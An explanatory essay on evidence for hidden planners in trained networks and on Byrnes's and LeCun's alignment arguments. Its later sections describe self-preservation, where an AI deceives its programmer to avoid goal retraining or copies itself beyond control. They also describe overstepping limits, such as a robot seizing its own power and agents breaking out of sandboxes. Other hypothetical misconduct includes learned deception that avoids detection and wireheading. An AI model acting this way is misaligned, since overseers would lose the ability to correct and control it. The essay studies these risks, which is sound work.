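Bengio and colleagues reply that the harmful pattern is rare at every level of loss, whatever produces it, and that training has no direct signal that would lead to it. This is close to Byrnes's hunch, and Hubinger's point about simplicity applies to it too. Bengio and colleagues can't calculate either quantity directly. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but failing to find them would not prove it. They also accept that an optimiser in the weights could in principle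 give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

The scaffold may plan or call on an AI agent, so the whole system can be an agent even if the predictor is not. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls. This division of labour resembles pairing a world model with a designed planner, but the bound does not apply to Byrnes's design. Bengio and colleagues exclude training on feedback from an agent's own actions, and his world model keeps learning from that kind of feedback.

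## Have planners been found inside trained networks?

Several research groups have found planning inside trained networks, most clearly in networks that choose actions. The evidence from networks that learned mainly by prediction is thinner, and none of the experiments below found a hidden planner.

### An agent that learned to plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained an agent on this game without giving it a world model or a search procedure. Their network runs through its three recurrent layers three times before each move and learns only from reward.

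Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. After 20 million steps of training, their agent solved 80% of test levels, compared with 14% for a large non-recurrent network and 21% for a network built to simulate possible futures. After a billion steps, the agent solved 99%, the non-recurrent network 96% and the simulating network 84%. The agent also solved considerably more levels when it had to wait before its first move.

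A large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the mechanism behind it. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them.

Bush and colleagues first looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's activations to read off some fact. For each square of the board, the probes tried to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. The probes used only the 32 activations at that square, yet they did far better than probes that received the raw board, because the network was storing its future route square by square in its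 activations.

The researchers read the map after every pass through the layers and watched plans form. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, which resembles a parallel bidirectional search. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra passes, the map became a better forecast of what the agent later did.

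The last test was to change the plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the map so that it marked the short route as "never" and pointed towards the long one. They tried this separately at each of the three layers:

| Route they altered | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
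| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The map therefore controls behaviour as well as predicting it. It also appeared at about the same point in training as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. This resolves, for at least one game, the doubt about whether gradient descent can reach a search algorithm in small steps. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from individual levels that the researchers inspected by eye.

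Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, traced the algorithm itself in a network of the same design with 1.28 million weights, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They didn't need probes, because individual channels of the network's memory (each a grid of numbers the size of the board) show where a box will move in a particular direction. They identified 59 channels that hold plans and 37 that mostly don't. Erasing the memory in the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, still reduced the share by 41.3%.

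The weights connecting these channels extend a route about one square at a time, straight ahead if possible and round a corner if not. Walls produce negative activation, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so the network can backtrack. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Extending a route correctly requires some information about what a push does, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe the weights as part of a learned transition model. When they multiplied these weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, had the same main features.

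### What the Sokoban agent is trying to achieve

In their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network "a mesa-optimizer model organism". A model organism here is a simple system that researchers study in place of the systems they worry about. Taufeeque and colleagues go further in their paper and conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist.

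A mesa-optimiser needs an objective, and this is the least settled part of the finding. In the slides, the researchers list "sort of a value function" among the things they identified, meaning the strength of activation along a route. Targets raise this strength, obstacles lower it, and it determines which competing route the network selects.

This quantity doesn't match the reward. The agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 for every step. If one route to a target takes 6 steps and another takes 10, the reward favours the shorter route by 0.4, so an accurate value function would score it higher. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations don't reflect route length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because plans grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. They used this to make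 the agent take the longer of two routes.

This is similar in form to the maze agent that learned to look for something red. The network selects routes by a criterion that mostly agreed with the reward in training but can disagree with it elsewhere. The disagreement is only about which way to push a box onto a target, though, and Taufeeque and colleagues call it benign. They did not report an objective that extends beyond the current level, or any sign that the network represents its own training. Whether the network has a mesa-objective depends on whether an activation pattern that settles a competition between routes counts as one, so the cautious wording in the slides seems about right.

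The agent also learned to walk in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more passes before it commits to a course of action. Four wasted steps reduce the reward by 0.4 and finishing adds 10, so the delay makes up for the lost reward if it raises the chance of finishing by 4 percentage points. Reward can therefore train a network to create extra time for computation as well as to use it.

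These findings are unsurprising on Byrnes's view, because the network was trained only to choose actions for reward, though they weaken any argument that a network can't search unless its designers build search in. Millidge thought that tree search needs repetition, which this network's design provides. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrent layers.

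### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, combines a network with a Monte Carlo tree search that programmers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a word. With a single pass per move, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

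Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version does not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

To test this, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. This technique, called activation patching, measures how much the decision depends on what the network has stored at that square. In the tenth layer, patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the unrelated squares lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to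 reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head carries information back from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

A search compares several lines of play, so looking ahead along one line is not enough to show that a network searches. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested for this comparison on 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probes' accuracy was low for the seventh and the results varied widely by type of position.

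Leela counts against the view that a built-in planner removes the pressure for another one. Its search is very strong, and the network learned to look ahead anyway. The loss for the network's move probabilities explains why:

$$L=-\sum_m \pi(m)\,\ln p(m)$$

Here $\pi(m)$ is the share of the search's visits that went to move $m$, and $p(m)$ is the probability the network gives it. Suppose the search devotes 90% of its visits to a sacrifice and 10% to a quiet move. A network that can't tell which is better gives each 50% and has a loss of 0.69. If it can anticipate what the search will discover, it gives 90% and 10%, and the loss falls to 0.33. (The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the recorded searches of an earlier model, but the incentive is the same.)

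This finding is limited evidence about world models, because the network is the part of the system that proposes moves and is trained to match the result of a search. A world model that only has to predict the board after a given move has no such target. The finding is most relevant to MuZero, where a loss based on search results also trains the dynamics function.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They read off the network's top-ranked move after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these positions, but the last layers had replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. When the researchers altered the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's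 threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

The training target didn't cause these errors, since Leela's search would have given the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits on these puzzles. The preference for safety was probably sensible in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it fails. Quality of play alone is therefore a poor guide to what the network has computed, and anyone looking for hidden planners has to show both that a planner exists and that it controls the output.

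### Language models that choose a word in advance

Language models are closer to being predictors, because they first learn to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They replaced parts of the network with a trained substitute that breaks the network's activity into millions of features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influence one another and checked the results by changing features in the original model.

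In one test, Claude continued a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Its second line compares a man's hunger to a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like", which introduces the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model prepared for "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the matching word 70% of the time.

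Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the method may miss the planning. They say their tracing gives a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published cases are successes rather than a representative sample. Anthropic also trained Claude further after pretraining, and the experiment doesn't separate what the model learned by prediction from what it learned later.

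In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce a later word and also causes it to choose earlier words that fit that word. They call the first condition forward planning and the second backward planning. This test is stricter than checking whether a probe can predict a future word. A probe could predict the later terms of 0, 2, 4, 6 from a model that is writing them, although the task needs no planning.

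A simple test for planning uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" follows it. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Removing the features for words such as "accountant" made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the same features by five made "an" much more likely.

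Couplets gave a different result. The largest of the five models rhymed about 60% of the time, and inserting features for a new rhyme changed the last word to match in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models represented the sound they needed, but this had little effect on the earlier words in the line.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest two reasons planning appears late. Planning is hard to learn, so a model may first exhaust simpler ways to reduce its loss. Pretraining also supplies the correct preceding words, so a model that fails to predict "an" still sees it before predicting "accountant". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes that help, and they expect this kind of training to create more pressure to plan.

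Other work also suggests that planning grows with scale but seldom reaches far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares probes placed at the line break to predict the rhyme with probes placed at the first word after it. The line-break probes' advantage rose from 0.11 in a Gemma-3 model with 1 billion weights to 0.38 in one with 27 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning even in the smallest models tested, and shows that a simple change to the activations can redirect it.

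For step-by-step reasoning, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that probes become less accurate the further ahead they predict, up to eight tokens. The exceptions are tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern, where the objection about 0, 2, 4, 6 applies. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports an equally steep decline with distance, although the signal strengthens as the context grows.

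The goals in these experiments are small and local. The goal of ending a line with *rabbit* comes from the poem, and a different first line would produce a different goal, much as the goal in the robot's forecast came from the woman with the parcel. Hanna and Ameisen also found separate mechanisms for separate tasks, which is some evidence against the single shared planner in Ruthenis's sketch. But these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and planning increased with size, so the results can't rule out more elaborate planning in larger systems.

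### Learning algorithms inside networks

The clearest case of an optimiser in a pure predictor is one that does not plan. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest version, each sequence has its own fixed rule for turning one item into the next, so the network has to infer the rule from the items it has already received.

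They argue that it does so by fitting a small temporary model, $\Phi$, which exists only in the activations. The quantity it reduces is the squared error on the sequence so far:

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

In the sequence 1, 2, 4, every number is twice the one before. If $\Phi$ starts at 0, the slope of the error is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10, and a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $\Phi$ to 1. A second step moves it to 1.5 and a third to 1.75. The prediction for the next number is $4\Phi$, so it goes from 0 to 4, 6 and then 7, approaching the correct answer of 8.

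Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. They also described how several layers can first transform the data so that a single step comes close to the best fit. Their construction requires neighbouring items to be stored together, so they checked whether trained networks do this. A probe could recover item 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50.

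This is a mesa-optimiser under the 2019 definition, and training on prediction error alone produced it. Its objective is to fit the sequence, which is nearly the same as the training objective, and it searches over settings of a temporary model rather than over actions. Byrnes expected good predictors to contain harmless internal search of this kind. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise say it isn't agentic.

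Training with reward can also produce a learning algorithm. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2018 that a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning on many related tasks could learn new ones after its weights were frozen. Given two slot machines with unknown odds, such a network tries both, tracks the results in its activations, and settles on the better one. Guez and colleagues cite this work in support of the idea that general recurrent networks can learn model-based behaviour.

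Wang and colleagues proposed the same arrangement as a theory of the brain's prefrontal cortex. The review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* describes the general idea as one learning algorithm giving rise to a second, more efficient one. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, used this idea to build a network that learns which computations to perform, weighing the benefit of each against the resources it uses. In simple choice tasks, the network came close to the best possible strategy.

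Training can therefore produce the kind of choice that Yudkowsky's argument about predictors starts from. But these networks learned from reward, and their choices served the task. The experiments also don't test the rest of his argument.

### Agents contain world models, but the converse does not follow

The Sokoban network learned part of a transition model although nobody trained it to predict the board. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that something like this has to happen in any sufficiently general agent. They consider an agent that accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ steps. Its chance of achieving any of them must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of how likely an action $a$ in state $s$ is to lead to state $s'$, with an error of at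 most

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts and $\delta$ is 0.1. If the robot can handle goals of 11 steps, the error is at most 0.22. With goals of 101 steps, it is at most 0.07.

The proof extracts the estimate by making the agent choose between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, someone could ask the robot to try the door 100 times and commit to either having it open at most $k$ times or having it open more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which the robot's choice switches shows roughly how often the door opens.

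The result holds for any architecture or training method. It assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part of their environment. Richens and colleagues also prove that the conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate results, since their choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

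The theorem shows that the agents it covers contain world models, but the converse doesn't hold. A table that lists the probability of every next state for every state and action is a perfect world model, yet it contains no goal and doesn't rank actions. "Contain" here means only that the agent's policy carries enough information to reconstruct a world model. The agent may have no separate component for prediction.

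The theorem does suggest that a hidden planner could achieve a wide range of long-term goals through its predictions only if it encoded how those predictions change the outside world. Cohen and Hutter argue that a predictor would probably not learn this from a fixed dataset.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests the dynamics module of a model-based agent, the component Byrnes's claim is about. The MuZero studies described earlier measured how accurate MuZero's learned model is and what its hidden states represent, but they didn't test whether the dynamics function computes plans of its own.

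| System | Training signal | What researchers found | Did it have a goal of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Reward | A two-way search on an internal map, and part of a transition model | Its preference between routes differs slightly from the reward; no separate goal found |
| Leela's network | Results of a tree search | Look-ahead to the third move, with weaker signs up to the seventh; later layers sometimes override it | None found; look-ahead helps it to match the search |
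| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Next-word prediction, then further training | Rhyme words chosen before the line in about half of the poems | None found; the target word comes from the poem |
| Qwen-3, up to 14 billion weights | Next-word prediction, then further training | Planning for the next few words, with little preparation for rhymes | None found |
| Transformers on artificial sequences | Prediction error | A temporary model fitted by an internal learning algorithm | No; it fits the sequence in order to predict it |
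| Recurrent networks trained on many tasks | Reward | A learning algorithm that works with frozen weights | None found; it pursues the reward of each task |
| World models in MuZero and DreamerV3 | Reward, value and policy losses in MuZero; mainly prediction error in DreamerV3 | No test for planning in these experiments | Unknown |

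## What can go wrong without a hidden planner?

Even if researchers found no hidden planner in a capable agent's world model, the agent would still have the planner its designers built. That planner would carry out whatever plan the learned value function scored highest. Byrnes thinks hidden planners are unlikely in such agents, but he expects the agents themselves to be dangerously misaligned by default. He gives his current view in *The technical alignment problem* (last revised in January 2026), part of a 2022 series on brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI).

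### Two meanings of inner alignment

Byrnes uses "outer alignment" to mean that the reward function matches the designers' intentions, and "inner alignment" to mean that the value function matches the reward function. The value function should predict the reward that each plan the planner proposes would bring. Other researchers call a failure of outer alignment "specification gaming" and a failure of inner alignment "goal misgeneralisation".

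The terms come from the 2019 paper, where they describe a training process that searches over whole algorithms.

| | Hubinger and colleagues | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | The base objective matches the programmers' intentions | The reward function matches the designers' intentions |
| Inner alignment | The mesa-objective matches the base objective | The value function correctly predicts reward |
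| Location of the agent's goal | Somewhere in a trained network, if it has a goal at all | In the value function, which the designers put there |
| Inner failure in humans | Natural selection favoured spreading genes, but someone decides not to have children | Someone looks forward to a dish and finds it disgusting |

Evidence against hidden planners is reassuring only about inner alignment in the 2019 sense, because the value function in Byrnes's design can be wrong even if every module does only its own job. Byrnes nonetheless thinks the two senses of the term are more similar than different.

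### What the value function should equal

In 2021, Byrnes wrote that the value function would inevitably differ from the reward function, since the two take different inputs. Demski objected that nobody wants them to be equal. In standard reinforcement learning, the value function should solve the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. These values depend on the reward function and on the world model, or ideally on the real world.

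Demski's example is an agent that earns reward for being high up. Near the top of a slide its reward is high, but its value is low because it will soon be at the bottom. Suppose the reward equals the agent's height in metres and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that is slipping from a height of 3 metres and can't climb back up gets 3 now and nothing afterwards, so its value is 3. An agent on a box 1 metre high can stay there and collect 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. If the value function copied the reward function, the agent would choose the slide.

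Byrnes accepted the correction, and *My AGI Threat Model* now compares the value function with the sum of the rewards. Demski also wanted the value function to be almost never catastrophically wrong, not just accurate on average, because a planner looks for the plan with the highest score. For example, a value function might score 10,000 plans and be exactly right about 9,999 of them, none of which is worth more than 10. If it gives the remaining plan a score of 100 when the true value is −1,000, its average error is only 0.11, but the planner chooses that plan.

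### How the value function can go wrong

The reward history may fit several goals. Suppose the delivery robot loses 10 points whenever its supervisor discovers that it has lied about a parcel, and she discovers every lie it tells in training. A value function that penalises lying and one that penalises getting caught then predict the same rewards for everything the robot has done. They predict different rewards for a lie that would gain the robot 2 points by saving it a trip, and that the supervisor has only a 5% chance of discovering.

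| What the value function penalises | Score for lying | Score for telling the truth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 2 − 10 = −8 | 0 | Tell the truth |
| Getting caught lying | 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 | 0 | Lie |

If the supervisor misses some lies in training, the data favour the worse value function, which penalises getting caught rather than lying. Suppose the robot tells 80 lies while she is in the room and 20 while she is away, and she discovers all of the 80 and none of the 20. A value function that penalises lying wrongly predicts a penalty for the 20 undiscovered lies, while one that penalises getting caught is right every time. The second has learned the reward function correctly, but the reward function itself punishes getting caught, so the problem is now one of outer rather than inner alignment.

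Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, and he now believes that all behaviorist reward functions would lead to seriously misaligned AGI. The alternative is to make the reward depend partly on what the agent is thinking. For example, a system that reads the planner's internal states could penalise an intention to deceive, even if nobody would discover the deception. Byrnes expects many such plans to fail too, but he regards them as the only hope.

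The reward history is also consistent with a value function that values the reward signal itself. An agent with this value function would want to hack into its own reward function, which researchers call wireheading. Inner alignment is a doubtful target because a perfectly accurate value function would give a plan to wirehead a very high score, while an inaccurate one is misaligned by definition. Byrnes concludes that designers should prevent some updates even though they would make the value function more accurate. He also told Demski that wireheading isn't inevitable, because the agent chooses plans with its current value function, and noted that only some people are hedonists.

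Credit assignment can also go wrong. When a reward is higher or lower than the agent expected, the learning algorithm has to infer what caused the difference. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought it was true love, then found out she was coming down with the flu. An agent's world model may also lack the right concept. If the robot can't yet tell its supervisor from other people in uniform, her praise will raise the value it assigns to everyone in uniform. By default the agent won't try to avoid such mistakes, because it gets its goals from credit assignment.

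The meaning of a goal can also change as the world model grows. An agent might learn to do what its programmer wants while it still has a crude understanding of people and assumes the programmer's wishes are consistent. Later it learns that those wishes contradict each other and vary with the situation. The goal is still "do what the programmer wants", but it is no longer clear what that refers to. Byrnes points out that nobody can know when this will happen, and it may be after the agent has been helpful for seven years and people have come to rely on it.

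Finally, an agent may protect its present goals from retraining. People do this on a small scale when they put their phone across the room to avoid the temptation to check it, manipulating their own future rewards to serve a present goal. An AI whose goal is to cure cancer might predict that if its programmer edits that goal, it will stop working on cancer. The value function gives this outcome a low score, so the planner searches for a plan with a higher score, such as misleading the programmer. Staying switched on, keeping the same goals and gaining resources are useful for almost any long-term goal, a pattern known as instrumental convergence.

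In this example, the designed planner deceives without any mesa-optimiser. Continual learning isn't a reliable protection either. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a deceptively aligned agent must expect the threat of modification to end, but a sufficiently capable planner could expect to end it itself, perhaps by copying itself to a computer outside the programmers' control.

This is why Byrnes doubts that ordinary debugging will be enough. If an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners collects points by spinning in circles, engineers change the reward function and retrain it. He expects this method to keep working, and to produce increasingly impressive and profitable agents, until an agent plans well enough to treat the engineers' intervention as an obstacle. He considers it unrealistic to make interference impossible for a very intelligent agent, so by then the agent needs to be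 corrigible, meaning that it wants people to be able to correct it and switch it off. At the start of training its goals are random but it is too incompetent to interfere, so it has to become corrigible before it becomes capable of interfering.

### The dispute over LeCun's proposal

LeCun expects to avoid these problems by building the right costs into the agent as guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, some guardrails are broad, such as empathy and subservience to humans, and others are simple rules, such as "Don't run people over". In lecture slides from March, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the further training that developers use to adjust a language model's behaviour.

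In simplified form, the planner looks for the actions $a$ with the lowest total cost:

$$a^*=\arg\min_{a}\sum_t\Big[C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_t)+\sum_i G_i(\hat s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the state that the world model predicts at step $t$, $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the task is from completion, and each $G_i$ is the cost of breaking a guardrail. If the delivery robot's shortest route has a task cost of 5 but would knock over a child, at a cost of 1,000, the robot takes a longer route with a cost of 8. The guardrails belong to the intrinsic cost module, which training can't change. Every calculation also includes them, so nobody can remove them by rewording a request. This is an advantage if the costs measure the right things and the predictions are accurate.

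Byrnes objected in 2023 that nobody knows how to write such costs. Some of LeCun's suggestions would also work against human control. One is a drive like hunger, which a program could implement by checking the battery. If a robot with this drive predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply without their permission. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Leaving out these drives would not be enough, because an agent may need curiosity to learn, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to gain control.

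The costs that are meant to make the robot kind are harder to write. LeCun proposes, for example, that a robot should feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby. In Byrnes's reconstruction of how this might be coded, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone is praising the robot or is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and put it into the cost module. But a robot that strapped people to beds and gave them heroin until they thanked it constantly might get the highest ratings for company, joy and praise, and the lowest for pain. Byrnes thinks some failure of this kind is likely, though not necessarily this one.

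The frozen network has to rate scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to predict those ratings for plans unlike any the robot has tried. The planner's search makes both problems worse because it selects whatever the network or the critic overrates.

A reader noted that LeCun's cost module receives variables from the robot's learned world model rather than raw images. Byrnes asked how a fixed module could work if those variables kept changing. A guardrail that responds to the variable for "person" might fail if the world model later replaced that variable with several narrower ones. Another reader suggested that the world model could learn so slowly that it would change little over any five-year period, giving people and safeguards time to adapt. That would conflict with Byrnes's expectation that a capable agent must learn new ideas from conversations and use them.

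LeCun doesn't consider the design of the costs finished. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarises an interview in which he acknowledged that nobody has solved how to design or train guardrails that keep AI systems from doing intrinsically dangerous things. He still expects careful engineering to make them about as safe as jetliners. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, replied that governments regulate aviation strictly and AI hardly at all. The comparison also omits Byrnes's reason for expecting debugging to fail, which is that an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might make plans to avoid repair.

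LeCun also blames engineering for recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him saying the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes. Even if he is right, an agent that does exactly what its instructions specify when its designers wanted something else fits Byrnes's description of outer misalignment. Better sandboxes would limit the damage such an agent could do, but they wouldn't correct its goal.

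### When the critic or the actor is wrong

A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post raised two failures that can also happen without a hidden planner: a badly trained critic and an actor with a different target.

A critic can stay wrong because the agent's choices determine which data it gets. Suppose the robot has never used the goods lift. The critic gives the lift a value of 2, although its true value is 12, and correctly gives the stairs a value of 8. The robot therefore takes the stairs, and gets no data to correct its estimate of the lift unless it sometimes explores. If the critic had overrated the lift instead, the robot would have tried it and discovered the mistake. Learning this way is harmless when the lift is just slow, but in other cases the first trial could cause irreversible damage.

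The actor can go wrong even if the critic is perfect. If the post room was the brightest place in every training building, the actor might learn to go to the brightest place. In a new building that might be a stairwell, which the critic correctly gives a low score. An actor like the one in DreamerV3 would go there anyway, because it doesn't use the critic when it acts. A planner that searched would compare the critic's scores for its options and avoid the stairwell.

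LeCun's guardrails constrain the actor while it searches for low-cost actions, but the actor can also learn to imitate the results of its searches and then act directly. Unless the designers add a check on these direct actions, the actor will respect the guardrails only as well as it has learned to. Safety would then depend on training, much as it does in a fine-tuned language model, which weakens LeCun's claim to safety by design.

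### More hopeful views of learned values

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes that LeCun's design might be repairable. Byrnes had worried that a robot with both selfish and kind drives would be torn between them, with no guarantee that the kind drives would win. The reply points out that people are torn in the same way, and suggests that such conflict may even be necessary for a useful or safe intelligence.

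It proposes a module called the Altruism Controller, which would record how much altruistic and self-interested costs usually contribute to each type of plan. Saving power may reasonably matter most when the robot moves its arm, but a plan for the whole day should depend mostly on its effects on people. If a plan for the day depended much more than usual on gaining resources, the controller would make the robot reconsider at a more abstract level.

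Such a controller might detect a robot that had started securing its own power supply. It would be less useful against the robot that gives people heroin, because that plan gets its high score from the kind costs. The reply accepts that the controller could fail and that the robot could tamper with it, but notes that other practical approaches to alignment aren't provably safe either. It also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether a plan reflects human understanding of subjects such as ethics, psychology and physics. Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code to write for this, even to satisfy just one opinionated person.

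Another reason for hope is that a good world model should contain good concepts. Belrose suggests that models trained on similar data might converge on similar concepts and values. If so, the value function could attach value to something close to what people mean by honesty. Byrnes agrees that a capable agent would understand its designers' intentions, but he doesn't think it would therefore adopt them. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created us and meant us to eat our children. We would understand their intention and still refuse to follow it.

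Language models seem to have learned to follow many instructions sensibly. Byrnes thinks this is because they get most of their abilities by imitating people, and *The technical alignment problem* argues that the benefit won't carry over to agents that have to find their own solutions through reinforcement learning. If he is right, training agents by imitation as far as possible and using reward sparingly could preserve some of that benefit.

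Byrnes thinks the problem probably has a solution, because people have innate drives and many people are kind. In the discussion of LeCun's design, he guessed that the human counterpart of the intrinsic cost module would take only hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, lines of pseudocode, and that only some of these would matter for AGI. As far as he knows, nobody has worked out what those lines are.
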